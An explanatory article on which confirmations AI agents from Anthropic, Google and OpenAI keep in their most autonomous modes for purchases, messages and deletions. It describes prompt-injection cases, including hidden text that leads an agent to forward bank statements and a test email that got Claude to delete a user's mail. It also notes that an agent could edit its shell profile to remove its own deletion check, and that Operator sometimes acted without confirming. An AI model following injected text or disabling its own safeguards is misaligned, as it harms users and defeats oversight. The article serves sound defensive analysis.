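# Confirmations that users cannot switch off in AI agents: purchases, messages and deletions

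## What is a non-waivable confirmation?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a user through a browser, applications, files or a command line. Many agents ask for confirmation before some actions, which means they say what they are about to do and wait for the user to allow or refuse it. Many products let users turn confirmations off, but some of those products still require them before certain actions, including payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletions. A confirmation is non-waivable if the user cannot remove it through any setting or earlier approval.

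Suppose a user wants an agent to repeat last week's grocery order, email her landlord about a dripping tap and clear out a folder of old downloads. She switches approvals off, types the three requests and leaves for work. The agent opens the shop's site, fills the basket and reaches the button that places the order. It may press the button, stop to ask her a question, ask her to press the button herself, or report that it does not make purchases. It has the same kinds of options when it is about to send the email and when it is about to delete the files permanently. It can also stop earlier for smaller reasons, for instance if the shop requires her to log in again or accept new terms.

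She changed her permission mode, the setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking first. A product's full-autonomy mode is the permission mode with the fewest prompts. Its name varies by product. In mid-2026 it was "Skip all approvals" in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, "Bypass Approvals" in Snowflake's *Permission modes* and, for some apps and accounts, "Allow all actions" in ChatGPT's app settings. Some products also have an intermediate mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the ones it judges unsafe. This is a safety check but not a confirmation, because it doesn't ask the user anything.

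A user who chooses the full-autonomy mode gives up the chance to review an action before it happens. Voluntarily giving up a protection like this is called a waiver. The term "non-waivable" comes from law, where there are some protections that people cannot give up this way. The user could also waive the confirmation without changing any setting, by writing "pay whatever it comes to and don't check with me" in her request. This is advance approval, which means permission given before the details of the action are known.

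A confirmation is non-waivable only if the user cannot turn it off, either in the settings or by an instruction in the request. Many confirmations can be waived by an instruction. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents on its models, has different rules for different actions. As of 4 June 2026, it treated an explicit instruction in the opening request as enough for logging in to a site the user named, uploading files, or moving and renaming them. For deleting data, sending messages and confirming payments, it told developers to have the agent ask at the moment of action. An agent that followed the guide could therefore move the old downloads into an archive folder because the original request said to, but would have to ask the user just before deleting them.

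A user who switches approvals off may not have considered prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file to try to make the agent act against her wishes. Suppose the agent reads the landlord's last email before replying, and someone who has broken into the landlord's account has added a line in white text telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements. If the agent follows this instruction, it sends an email she never asked for from her own address. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists a similar case, in which a malicious instruction makes the agent send the user's mail to an outside service without her knowledge. For the same reason, OpenAI tells developers that only direct instructions from the user count as permission, so that text on a web page cannot both request a purchase and approve it.

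### Five arrangements

Products handle the pay button, the "Send" button and the delete command in five ways, which differ in what the user can still get done and whether she has to be present.

The weakest kind is a confirmation that is only the default, so the agent asks until the user changes mode. In Snowflake's coding agent, as of 22 May 2026, a picker in the corner of the chat box could turn off confirmations for terminal commands, file edits and database queries in every project on the machine. A user who has turned confirmations off comes home to find the groceries ordered, the email sent and the folder empty. She has lost the last chance to notice that the agent was ordering ten cartons of milk instead of one.

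A second arrangement keeps the confirmation in full-autonomy mode but lets the user remove it through a deliberate step that is more laborious than picking a mode from a menu. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a good example as of 24 November 2026. Even with approvals off, it recognises most attempts to delete a short list of critical folders, such as the user's home folder or the one the agent is working in, and by default it does not allow them without asking. To remove that prompt, the user must start the program with a special variable whose name includes a warning, "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY". Claude Code ignores the variable in settings files, so a file from somebody else's project cannot set it for the user. A user who knows about this step and completes it can still have everything done unattended, but hardly anyone does so by accident.

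Some confirmations are non-waivable in the strict sense. Snowflake exempts a handful of tools from automatic approval "regardless of approval mode or admin policy", including the ones for running code inside a live web page and for reading the clipboard. The buttons on the prompt can't waive the confirmation either, so a user who approves such a tool is asked again at the next use. Snowflake gives prompt injection as its reason for the web-page tool, since a hostile page could otherwise exploit a permission that the user gave for something harmless.

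Under this arrangement, the user can still have all three errands done, but she has to be there to confirm them. The agent can do nearly all the work first. Google's instructions for developers suggest that the agent fill in every field and stop just before the final, irreversible click. She might get three questions or only one, because OpenAI's guidance allows an agent to group several risky actions if they are imminent and well defined. The errands can't be completed while she is in a meeting. Snowflake warns that a scheduled task will stall when it reaches a prompt. Claude Code puts a two-minute limit on its prompt for critical folders and treats silence as a refusal, so that the agent can get on with something else.

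In a hand-off, the user must perform the step herself instead of just approving it. She takes over the browser and presses the pay button, after which the agent can resume. As of 27 July 2026, Google listed finalising a payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account as steps at which its Chrome agent may ask the user to take over. Buying groceries this way takes her more effort, and she must be able to reach the screen where the agent is working, but she sees the total on the shop's own page. A person who answers a confirmation may see only the agent's description of what it is about to do, and the agent may have misread the page.

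The last arrangement is the prohibited action, which the agent will not take even if the user approves it. As of 30 August 2026, Anthropic's Chrome agent was prohibited from making purchases and permanent deletions, including emptying the trash, in all permission modes. Users can still do these things themselves, and a prohibition can look much like a hand-off when the user presses the pay button. But a hand-off is a step in the agent's task, in which the agent prepares the action, gives up control and resumes work afterwards, while a prohibition doesn't guarantee that the agent will do any of these things.

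A single product can use several of these arrangements, and may well treat purchases, messages and deletions differently. Google's Chrome agent hands payments off to the user, but asks for confirmation before sending a message or modifying the user's data. Asking whether a product has non-waivable confirmations is therefore not much use without specifying the action.

A confirmation that users cannot switch off can still fail to appear, because "non-waivable" describes the setting, not how reliably the agent asks. Google writes that its agent "aims to" ask and "may" hand over, and the same help page lists completing a purchase without the user's permission among the mistakes the agent can make.

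### Who imposes the stop

So far, the company that makes the agent has been the one preventing users from switching off the confirmation. Others can do this too, and a user who wants to skip the confirmation would have to persuade whoever requires it.

Many agents are products that developers build on another company's model. The user's grocery agent might be one of these, running on Google's Gemini. As of 7 September 2026, Google listed seven categories of action that could trigger a confirmation, including payments, communications and data modification, and let developers disable some of them. In Google's example, a developer disables the data-modification category for an agent that archives old log files. This setting is only a preference, and the model may still trigger a confirmation. The app's user does not see these settings. If the developer leaves the payment category on and offers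 no switch of its own, the user cannot change the payment confirmation, though the developer can.

Developers can also keep a confirmation from reaching the user. When Gemini flags an action as needing approval, the developer's program has to show the user a question. Google instructs developers to do this, but the function in its sample code is a stub that prints the reason for the flag and returns "CONTINUE". An app that shipped with the stub would go ahead without asking the user.

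An employer can make confirmations mandatory on work accounts. As of 7 September 2026, OpenAI let administrators of a ChatGPT workspace choose one approval setting for everyone and a different one for a particular app. OpenAI says that workspace members may see prompts that follow their employer's policy, while people with personal accounts may see their own permission settings. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the same power in Claude Code as of 23 September 2026. An organisation can mark a connector, which is a link to an outside service such as a mail system, as requiring confirmation. In sessions where that marking takes effect, no permission mode approves the connector automatically. Administrators can also block the full-autonomy mode. Snowflake's exempt tools are stricter, because even an administrator cannot remove the confirmation.

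A Claude Code user can bind herself by writing an "ask rule" for a given command. The rule still triggers a prompt if she later changes to a mode that switches all other prompts off. She can delete the rule whenever she likes, so this confirmation is waivable.

Shops can also require the buyer's confirmation, whatever the agent's settings. UCP's *Checkout Capability* is part of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a draft standard through which agents and shops can exchange orders. In the version of 28 July 2026, the buyer must finalise the checkout by hand on a trusted screen unless the parties support payment mandates, which are recorded and usually signed instructions that set out what an agent may buy and within which limits. A shop can also declare that an order is complete but still needs the buyer's review. The draft's example is a store that wants extra verification for orders over $500.

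In *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, a developer reports that an agent's order had line items, totals and delivery details and passed every format check. Shopify's system still returned a message that software could not complete the checkout, with a link to the shop's own page. Shopify documents this escalation as a normal part of its checkout tools. For the user in the example, it is a hand-off that the maker of her agent cannot remove, so she would have to use a different shop to avoid it.

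A notice on a website is weaker than the refusal in the forum thread, because the notice only states what the shop expects of agents, while the refusal halts the order. In July 2025 Shopify added a line to its storefront code saying that no agent may complete a payment "without a final review step". PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents* quotes the Shopify engineer Ilya Grigorik, who said the company had only added a comment and had not changed any rule.

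Finally, the payment system can require its own confirmation after the agent and the shop have both allowed a purchase. For example, a bank may ask the cardholder to approve an online payment in its app, and neither the agent's permission mode nor the shop's policy can switch this off.

### She said not to ask

A shop or bank that requires confirmation can cite its own interest in the sale or the account. Confirmation is harder to justify when the agent's own maker requires it. A user may have turned confirmations off, despite any warning, and still have to confirm a grocery order she told the agent to place.

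Non-waivable confirmations are even stranger when users are responsible for what the agent does, because one would expect those users to choose the safeguards as well. Google tells users of its Chrome agent that they are responsible for what it does during a task, including unexpected purchases. Anthropic has Claude Code users accept responsibility for unchecked actions before they first enter the full-autonomy mode.

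The landlord's email provides part of an answer. The user waived confirmation for three errands, but she may never have meant to waive it for a fourth action that a stranger slipped in. An agent that has fallen for a prompt injection cannot reliably tell her requests from the stranger's, so a confirmation meant to catch the stranger's email will also interrupt hers. But Snowflake explicitly warns users that with approvals off an injected command "just runs", and a user who reads that and still switches approvals off has accepted the risk of an injected action as well as the risks of her own errands.

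## Which browser and desktop agents still stop in their most autonomous mode?

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each offered a browser agent that still stopped before some actions in its most autonomous mode. Payments had the most protection and outgoing messages the least. Whether an agent stops can also depend on how it carries out the action. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before sending an email through a web page, but the user may have turned off confirmation for emails sent through a connected app.

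Anthropic promises in *Use Claude Cowork safely* that, in every mode, its desktop agent asks before permanently deleting files, so that stop is fixed. Google writes that its Chrome agent aims to ask before it sends a message, and describes no setting that turns the question off. This is weaker evidence that the stop is fixed, because Google might have a setting it doesn't describe, and could add one later without breaking a promise.

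### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's AI model, Claude, read pages, click and type with the user's existing logins. In "Manually approve" mode, the agent asks before it acts. In "Automatically approve", a classifier model checks each action for risk, and the agent asks the user only when it needs to. In "Skip all approvals", the agent doesn't pause and the classifier doesn't run. Automatic approval came with the full release in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, users can still choose to approve actions by hand.

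Anthropic also restricts two lists of actions in all three modes. As of 12 November 2026, it required its agent to get the user's explicit permission before making permanent deletions, changing permission settings, granting authorisations or entering potentially sensitive information into websites. It prohibited the agent from making purchases or investment trades, creating accounts, handling card or identity data, modifying system files and following instructions found in emails or web pages.

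Anthropic still prohibited permanent deletions on 30 August 2026, but by 12 November it had moved them to the list of actions that need the user's permission. Claude can now empty a user's mail trash if she approves it first. However, the earlier ban also protected users who might approve a deletion without reading the request carefully.

Anthropic has tightened Claude for Chrome's rule on purchases and relaxed its rule on financial websites. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, said that Claude asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. An experimental "autonomous mode" kept "certain safeguards for highly sensitive actions", but Anthropic didn't list them, so the purchase confirmation may have applied only in the default mode. A year later, Anthropic prohibited purchases in every mode. The pilot version couldn't open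 financial websites, but the current version can with the user's permission.

Sending a message is on neither list, so in "Skip all approvals" the email to the landlord about the dripping tap would go out without a confirmation. An email that forwards the user's bank statements might still trigger one, because Claude needs permission to enter sensitive information into a page, but only if Claude recognises the information as sensitive. Messages are also missing from the exceptions to "Always allow actions on this site", a setting for trusted websites under which Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

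Anthropic writes that in "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask and "nothing checks its actions automatically". Taken literally, this contradicts the first list, since an agent that never pauses can't get permission for a deletion. Most likely, Anthropic is describing the mode in general terms and leaving the exceptions to the lists. It does the same for Cowork, its desktop agent. There it names one exception to "Skip all approvals", for connectors, but promises elsewhere that Claude will always ask before deleting files.

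The remark that nothing checks the actions is more worrying. It probably refers to the classifier, which runs only in the automatic mode. If so, the ban on purchases in "Skip all approvals" depends on Claude's training and instructions, and no separate program would block a purchase. Anthropic doesn't say this about the extension, but its *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* attributes similar limits on Claude's control of the whole computer to training and instructions, and warns that they aren't absolute.

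This matters because prompt injection manipulates the model itself. Hidden text on a web page that can get Claude to buy something may also convince it that the ban doesn't apply. Before the pilot, Anthropic tested Claude with an email that posed as an employer's request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic reports that its later defences stopped this particular attack.

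Anthropic's own account of the purchase rule isn't consistent either. As of 21 November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* has a different list of prohibited actions: stock trading, bypassing captchas, entering sensitive data and collecting facial images. The list omits purchases, and Anthropic holds users responsible for any that Claude makes. The permissions guide also differs on sensitive data, which Claude may enter with permission. Anthropic can ban purchases and still hold users responsible for them, since the ban may fail. But a user who reads only the safety advice won't learn that Claude isn't supposed to buy anything. The permissions guide is more detailed and mentions the ban twice, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic intends.

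The software developer Simon Willison doubted from the start that confirmations could make a product like this safe. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), he called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen, but thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the security risks. His objection applies to confirmations as well as permission modes, because each confirmation requires the user to make such a decision. On his view, Anthropic's change to the deletion rule made the extension less safe, even though the new stop is as fixed as the old one.

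### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It reads and edits files in folders the user has shared, uses connectors to services such as mail, and can operate a browser or the screen. It has the same three permission modes as the Chrome extension, but different rules.

The confirmation that Cowork users cannot switch off is for permanently deleting files. The user must select "Allow" in a prompt before the deletion goes ahead, even if they asked for it in their opening request. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic requires "explicit user permission" but doesn't specify whether the request itself could count.

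As of 27 October 2026, Anthropic did not promise that Cowork would stop before sending an email in "Skip all approvals" mode. It advised users to switch to "Manually approve" when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as when sending messages or making purchases, and not to schedule tasks that do either.

The advice on purchases only makes sense if Cowork can buy some things. Anthropic's ban on purchases appears in its rules for the Chrome extension, and the company says Cowork's built-in browser runs the same safeguards. The ban may therefore cover purchases on web pages but not those made through a connector to a shop. Anthropic doesn't make this distinction explicitly, so a cautious user shouldn't rely on the ban outside the browser.

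She can add a stop for messages herself. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, as of 24 November 2026, explains how to set a single connector tool, such as the one that sends email, to "Always ask". Claude is then built to ask before each use of that tool, even in "Skip all approvals". The setting was still reaching users gradually, and it has several gaps:

- If the user later clicks "Always allow" for the tool or its group, even on her phone, the click overrides the setting.
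- Claude may be able to get the same information with another tool that the setting doesn't cover.
- A scheduled task may wait for her answer, or finish without using the tool at all.

This confirmation is waivable, like an "ask rule" in Claude Code, because the user who sets it can remove it. It lets the user choose "Skip all approvals" for everything else and still get a prompt before an email is sent.

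The deletion rule covers files, so it may not apply to a customer record or a calendar entry that Claude reaches through a connector. In "Automatically approve" mode, Anthropic makes an exception for tools that a connector marks as destructive. Claude either runs the automated check or asks the user before using such a tool, even if the user has set it to "Always allow". Anthropic lists no such exception for "Skip all approvals", so Claude could apparently delete records in that mode without asking.

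Some users can no longer choose the most permissive mode. Anthropic was rolling out a version that combines Cowork with ordinary chat, and the permission setting in its message box offers only the automatic and manual modes. Of these, the automatic mode has fewer prompts, and the classifier reviews most actions. Removing the most permissive mode limits what users can waive, but it doesn't add a confirmation for any particular action.

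Protections are weakest when Claude controls the screen directly, which Anthropic calls computer use. Claude asks before it first opens each application, and Anthropic blocks some sensitive ones by default, including investment and cryptocurrency platforms. Once the user has approved an application, Claude clicks and types in it without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. As of 14 November 2026, Anthropic said that it trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, modifying files or deleting them, but that Claude may occasionally do these things anyway.

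Anthropic writes that Claude always asks before permanently deleting files, but this may not hold for computer use. By Anthropic's own account, file operations go through permission checks, while computer use has no barrier between Claude and what is on the screen. The promise probably holds for Cowork's own file tools. If Claude selects the old downloads in the computer's file manager and empties the trash, its training may be the only safeguard.

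### Gemini in Chrome

Google's Chrome agent, auto browse, has no permission modes, so it stops at the same points for every user. Users can only turn it on or off. When a user gives it a task, it shows her a plan and waits until she clicks "Start Task". As of 26 August 2026, Google described no setting that removes the stops.

Besides messages, Google's list of confirmations covers submitting web forms and scheduling events. Deletions aren't listed, though "modifying your data" presumably covers them. When auto browse launched, The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reported that Google said the agent would ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or posting on social media. Now the user may have to complete the payment herself.

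Google's wording, with "may" and "aims to", is the most cautious of the three companies'. Google also lists unnecessary hand-offs among the agent's possible mistakes, which suggests that the model helps decide when to hand over. The cautious wording is not evidence that Gemini stops less often than Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic writes that Claude "always" asks before deleting files, but its error rate could still be the same as Gemini's, and only tests can show which agent asks more reliably.

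Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can use auto browse for tasks such as shopping and booking travel. The first time it needs the user's own Chrome browser, Chrome asks her to connect the two. After that, Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. It asks before it has chosen a shop or seen a price, so the confirmation is more like advance approval of the whole task than approval of a payment. Spark can also use a remote browser, which keeps working when the user closes her laptop. If a website there asks her to sign in, the task stops until she takes over.

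### ChatGPT

OpenAI required confirmations in its first browser agent, Operator, which it released in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. Buying the wrong pair of shoes would inconvenience the user, so Operator had to ask before completing a purchase. It also had to ask before sending emails or deleting calendar events. OpenAI had Operator refuse some riskier tasks altogether, including stock trades and banking transactions.

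A user's request to Operator did not count as confirmation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks it to delete all emails under a label. Operator selects the emails, says it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed. In OpenAI's tests, it asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation, so even this first version sometimes went ahead without it.

Operator also had a "watch mode" for sites where mistakes could do more damage, such as email services. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused until they returned. OpenAI later merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which kept both the confirmations and watch mode. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and now directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks (*ChatGPT agent*).

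ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and is meant for unattended use. The user can close her laptop, and the agent continues until it needs information, a login or a confirmation. Watch mode, by contrast, made her supervise the whole visit to a sensitive site. Confirmations therefore matter more in the cloud browser, because she may not be watching when something goes wrong.

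In the cloud browser, the user can choose whether ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website. The options are "Always ask"; "Auto approve", in which ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe; and "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. This is the only permission setting that OpenAI describes for the browser, and ChatGPT stops before a payment under all three options. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as of 28 November 2026, states that allowing a site doesn't remove the need to review an important action there. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* also describes permission to visit a site as separate from approval of important actions.

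The rule is less clear for messages and deletions. OpenAI requires confirmation for actions that may be difficult to undo or may commit the user to something, for instance financially or legally, and gives booking confirmations and payments as examples. A permanent deletion fits that description, but a routine email may not.

A stop can also leave a task unfinished. The MacStories reviewer found that the cloud browser sometimes prompted him to take over but had frozen, so he couldn't. When this happens, the user still controls the final step but can't complete it in the agent's browser.

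OpenAI gives a clearer list for the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app. As of 5 September 2026, *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that ChatGPT asks before making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions or sending messages on the user's behalf. OpenAI doesn't describe a way to turn these confirmations off, but sharing sensitive information is the only action for which it says ChatGPT asks again even if the user has already approved the website or task.

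Confirmation rules are looser when ChatGPT works through a connected app instead of a browser. As of 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Allow all actions" setting that lets ChatGPT perform an app's supported actions without further approval prompts. The standard menus that cover all apps at once don't include this setting, but it may be available for a single app or account. A user who chooses it for her mail app can let ChatGPT send emails without asking her to confirm each one.

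OpenAI still keeps some limits. When ChatGPT asks about an action that requires additional safety review, the prompt doesn't include the "Always allow" button. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action outright, and a saved approval doesn't override OpenAI's safety protections. But OpenAI doesn't specify which actions these limits cover, so users can't tell in advance whether ChatGPT will ask before acting in their mail app. Workplace administrators can also set an app to "Never ask", so the decision may not be the user's.

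The desktop app also has permission modes for work on the user's own computer. In the most permissive, "Full access", ChatGPT can edit any file and run commands without approval. As of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") warned that this significantly increased the risk of data loss, and listed no exception for deletions. The user has to enable the mode in the app's settings before she can select it, so she is less likely to waive approval by accident. After that, OpenAI does not promise that ChatGPT will ask again before deleting the old downloads.

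### When the developer decides

GPT Actions, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 to let custom versions of ChatGPT call outside services, has one of the clearest confirmations that users cannot switch off. According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, developers can mark an operation as "consequential". ChatGPT must then ask before every use and doesn't show the user an "always allow" button. OpenAI's example is booking and paying for a hotel room.

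The developer can also mark an operation as not consequential, which brings the button back. If the developer doesn't choose, ChatGPT shows the button only for GET requests, the web's standard method for fetching data. This default is careful, because any unlabelled operation that might change something needs confirmation each time. But it doesn't protect users if a developer marks a hotel payment as not consequential.

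Microsoft uses the same marker for plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, and advises developers to apply it, as a rule, to any action with side effects in an outside system. That would include sending an email, deleting a record or paying for something. Mistral, a French AI company, leaves more to the user of its Work agent. According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, when the agent asks about an action such as creating a calendar event, the user can choose "Always allow", and the agent won't ask about that function again during the session.

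### The rules side by side

In the table, "fixed" means the company has written that the agent still stops under the setting in the second column. "No documented switch" means the company promises that the agent will stop, or aims for it to, and describes no way to turn that off.

| Agent | Most autonomous setting | Payments | Messages | Permanent deletions | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | "Skip all approvals" | Prohibited; fixed | No stop listed | Asks; fixed | 12 Nov 2026 |
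| Claude Cowork | "Skip all approvals", where available | Advice to switch mode | Advice to switch mode; user can set "Always ask" for a connector tool | Asks for files; fixed | 27 Oct and 24 Nov 2026 |
| Claude computer use | Approval of each application | Trained to avoid transferring funds | No stop listed | Trained to avoid deleting files | 14 Nov 2026 |
| Gemini in Chrome | Only one mode | May hand off; no documented switch | Aims to ask; no documented switch | Aims to ask before modifying data; no documented switch | 26 Aug 2026 |
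| ChatGPT Work cloud browser | "Always allow" for websites | Asks; fixed | Asks if consequential; messages not named | Asks if hard to reverse; deletions not named | 28 Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT desktop app, built-in browser | No modes described | Asks; no documented switch | Asks; no documented switch | Asks; no documented switch | 5 Sep 2026 |
| ChatGPT connected apps | "Allow all actions", where available | User can remove the prompt, within safety limits | User can remove the prompt, within safety limits | User can remove the prompt, within safety limits | 1 Sep 2026 |
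| ChatGPT desktop app, local files | "Full access" | Not applicable | Not applicable | No stop listed | 3 Sep 2026 |

A user of Claude or ChatGPT may not know which row applies to her, because the agent often chooses how to carry out the task. In Cowork, Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and controls the screen only if neither works. If it has a connector to her mail service, it will normally use that for the email to her landlord. In "Skip all approvals", it then asks before sending only if she has set the sending tool to "Always ask". If there is no connector and Claude uses the browser, that setting doesn't apply, and the rules for Claude in Chrome don't require it to stop before sending a message.

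ChatGPT also chooses between connected apps and its cloud browser, and OpenAI recommends a connected app wherever one supports the task directly. Anthropic has the same preference and describes connectors as the fastest and most reliable path. But connected apps are also where a ChatGPT user may have switched confirmations off. A user who wants to be asked before every email has to check the permission for her mail app, even if ChatGPT has asked her before sending messages in its browser.

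## What do coding agents do about deletions when approvals are switched off?

Coding agents usually delete files by running terminal commands, which don't move the files to the trash. On Mac and Linux the usual command is `rm`, and `rm -rf ~` erases the user's entire home folder. The code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Snowflake's coding agent each offer a full-autonomy mode with no documented confirmation for such a command. Claude Code still asks for confirmation by default. In May 2026 Anthropic described no way to turn this off, but by November a user could do so by setting one variable.

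### How Claude Code's confirmation became removable

Users can start Claude Code's full-autonomy mode, `bypassPermissions`, with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Around 1 May 2026 Anthropic dropped this mode's confirmations for writing to sensitive places, such as the folder where Git stores a project's version history, but kept the confirmation for catastrophic deletions. As of 25 May, Anthropic's guide *Configure permissions* said that deleting the home folder or the root of the filesystem, which contains every other folder, still triggered it. The guide called the prompt a "circuit breaker against model error", so it was mainly meant to catch an agent's mistaken commands.

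By 23 September Anthropic had a longer list, which it called critical paths:

- the root and every folder directly inside it, such as `/usr`
- the user's home folder
- Windows drives and their top-level folders
- the folder the agent is working in, and every folder that contains it

The last entry makes the confirmation relevant to ordinary work, because an agent has more reason to delete things around its project than at the root of the disk. By 24 November, Claude Code also required confirmation for commands that delete whole folders on an external drive.

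Version 2.1.281 added the two-minute countdown to the prompt. If the user presses any key, the countdown stops and the prompt waits for her answer. If three prompts in a session time out, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind without asking until she sends a new message. On 22 October, Anthropic (2026) changed the desktop app and the VS Code editor so that Claude Code denies the command immediately and suggests how to rewrite it, instead of asking as it does in the terminal. The user can still run the command herself.

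Version 2.1.311 introduced the "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY" variable, which removes the confirmation in terminal sessions. The confirmation had no documented switch in May, but users could now waive it by taking a deliberate step in a prescribed way.

According to the release notes in Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Anthropic also changed some other tool calls in mid-November so that they require approval even with approvals switched off, or fail where nobody can give it.

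### Why an allow rule cannot approve the deletion

Before running each shell command, Claude Code checks it for an `rm` or `rmdir` whose target is on the list. The program does this independently of the AI model, which makes the confirmation more reliable than the purchase ban on Claude's computer use, which depends on the model's training. An injected instruction may lead the model to try to delete the home folder, but the program will still check the command.

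A user can write an allow rule such as `Bash(rm *)`, which approves every `rm` command in advance. The user probably had temporary files in mind, but the rule also matches `rm -rf ~`. Anthropic doesn't let any allow rule approve a deletion that Claude Code recognises as critical. This fits the aim of guarding against model error, since someone who approves a whole class of commands can't know which mistakes the agent will make with them.

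The same restriction applies to one kind of hook, a script that users attach to Claude Code to check commands before they run. But another kind, the `PermissionRequest` hook, can answer permission prompts for the user, including this one in modes that ask. Anthropic already documented that in September, so a user who could write a short script could have approved every prompt automatically without the new variable. By the strict definition, users could therefore already waive the confirmation then, though by a more obscure method.

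Some commands count as critical because an empty variable would make them dangerous. Programmers often store a folder's name in a variable, so `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` empties whichever folder `DIR` names. If `DIR` is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and starts deleting from the root. Claude Code asks for confirmation when it sees this pattern, even if `DIR` has a sensible value. The agent can rewrite the command as `rm -rf "${DIR:?}"/*`, which makes the shell stop with an error if `DIR` is empty and normally passes the check.

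### What the check misses

Anthropic warns that the check can miss commands. The check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so a script in another programming language could delete the same files without triggering a confirmation. *Compare Versions*, a copy of Claude Code's release notes, lists a bug in which the check missed `rm -rf $HOME` if the home folder's stored path ended in a slash. Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a command can write to, but sandboxed commands can still delete the working folder.

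Files can also be lost without the agent issuing a delete command, in which case a confirmation for `rm` does not help. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205*, a copy of the notes for a July 2026 release, records a fix for a Windows bug in which removing a worktree (an extra working copy of a project) could delete files outside it.

The most important limit is that the confirmation covers only the folders on its list. A user who asks Claude Code to clear out `~/Downloads/old` or a folder of family photos in `bypassPermissions` mode gets no confirmation, unless she started the agent in that folder or one inside it. Most deletions that people regret are much smaller than a home folder, and this confirmation was not meant to catch them.

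Claude Code also raises false alarms. When it can't reliably parse a command, it prompts the user in case the command contains a dangerous deletion, and Releasebot lists a fix for misleading `rm` warnings on commands that contained no `rm`. A user who has seen several false alarms may understandably want the prompt gone. But the variable removes the prompt for obvious deletions, where it's most useful, as well as for unreadable commands.

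Windows users may face a stricter rule. When the agent uses PowerShell, Microsoft's command line, Claude Code blocks it from deleting the home folder or a system folder with `Remove-Item`, in every mode and without asking the user. The variable doesn't change this, because it applies to other tools. So a user could let the agent delete her home folder with `rm`, but the same deletion would still be blocked in PowerShell.

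### Why the opt-out works only at launch

Anthropic doesn't explain why the variable has to be set before Claude Code starts, but its other rules suggest one reason is to prevent a stranger's project from setting it for the user. Claude Code also ignores project settings that would start a session in `bypassPermissions` mode, and Anthropic gives the same reason for a similar rule in its cloud sessions.

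The first reason doesn't explain why Claude Code also ignores the variable in the user's personal settings file, which doesn't come with any project. The second reason is probably that an agent running with approvals off can normally edit settings files, including personal ones. If the variable worked there, a confused or hijacked agent could remove the confirmation meant to restrain it. A running session doesn't pick up a variable set outside it, so the user has to set this one before the agent begins work.

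In `bypassPermissions` mode, the agent can get around this barrier by editing the shell profile, a file that the terminal reads whenever it opens. The agent can do this without asking, and one added line sets the variable for all future sessions. Anthropic partly addresses this by having Claude Code print a line at startup when the variable is set, and Anthropic tells users who didn't set it to check their shell profile. The barrier is also weaker for users who add the line themselves, because they take the deliberate step once and never see the confirmation again.

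Claude Code also ignores the variable when there are signs that someone wants more control. Any rule that denies or requires confirmation for shell commands, file edits or file reads keeps the deletion prompt on. The variable has no effect in plan mode, in sessions that Claude Code starts for the user, or when the program can't read an organisation's settings. This design is cautious because it keeps the confirmation when it is unclear what the user or her employer wants.

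### Auto mode replaces the question with a judgment

Anthropic (2026) launched auto mode in March as a research preview for people who wanted fewer prompts without giving up all protection. By November it was the default for new sessions in the terminal and VS Code. A classifier reviews most risky actions and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user asked for.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't argue for a deletion, and hidden text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reasons about the flagged actions to reduce false alarms.

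The default rules cover far more deletions than the critical-path list does. They stop the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, mass-deleting cloud storage, and running Git commands that would discard unsaved changes or commands such as `terraform destroy`, which tears down servers and databases. Ishikawa (2026) reported in *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* that the blocks on destructive Git and infrastructure commands came in June.

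A user can lift many of these blocks by telling the agent that the action is allowed, but Anthropic requires her to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because a force push overwrites the shared history of a particular branch of a project and she hasn't said which branch. An approval normally covers one action, unless she says it also applies to later ones. Some blocks remain even after a well-worded approval, and to get past them she has to leave auto mode and answer an ordinary confirmation.

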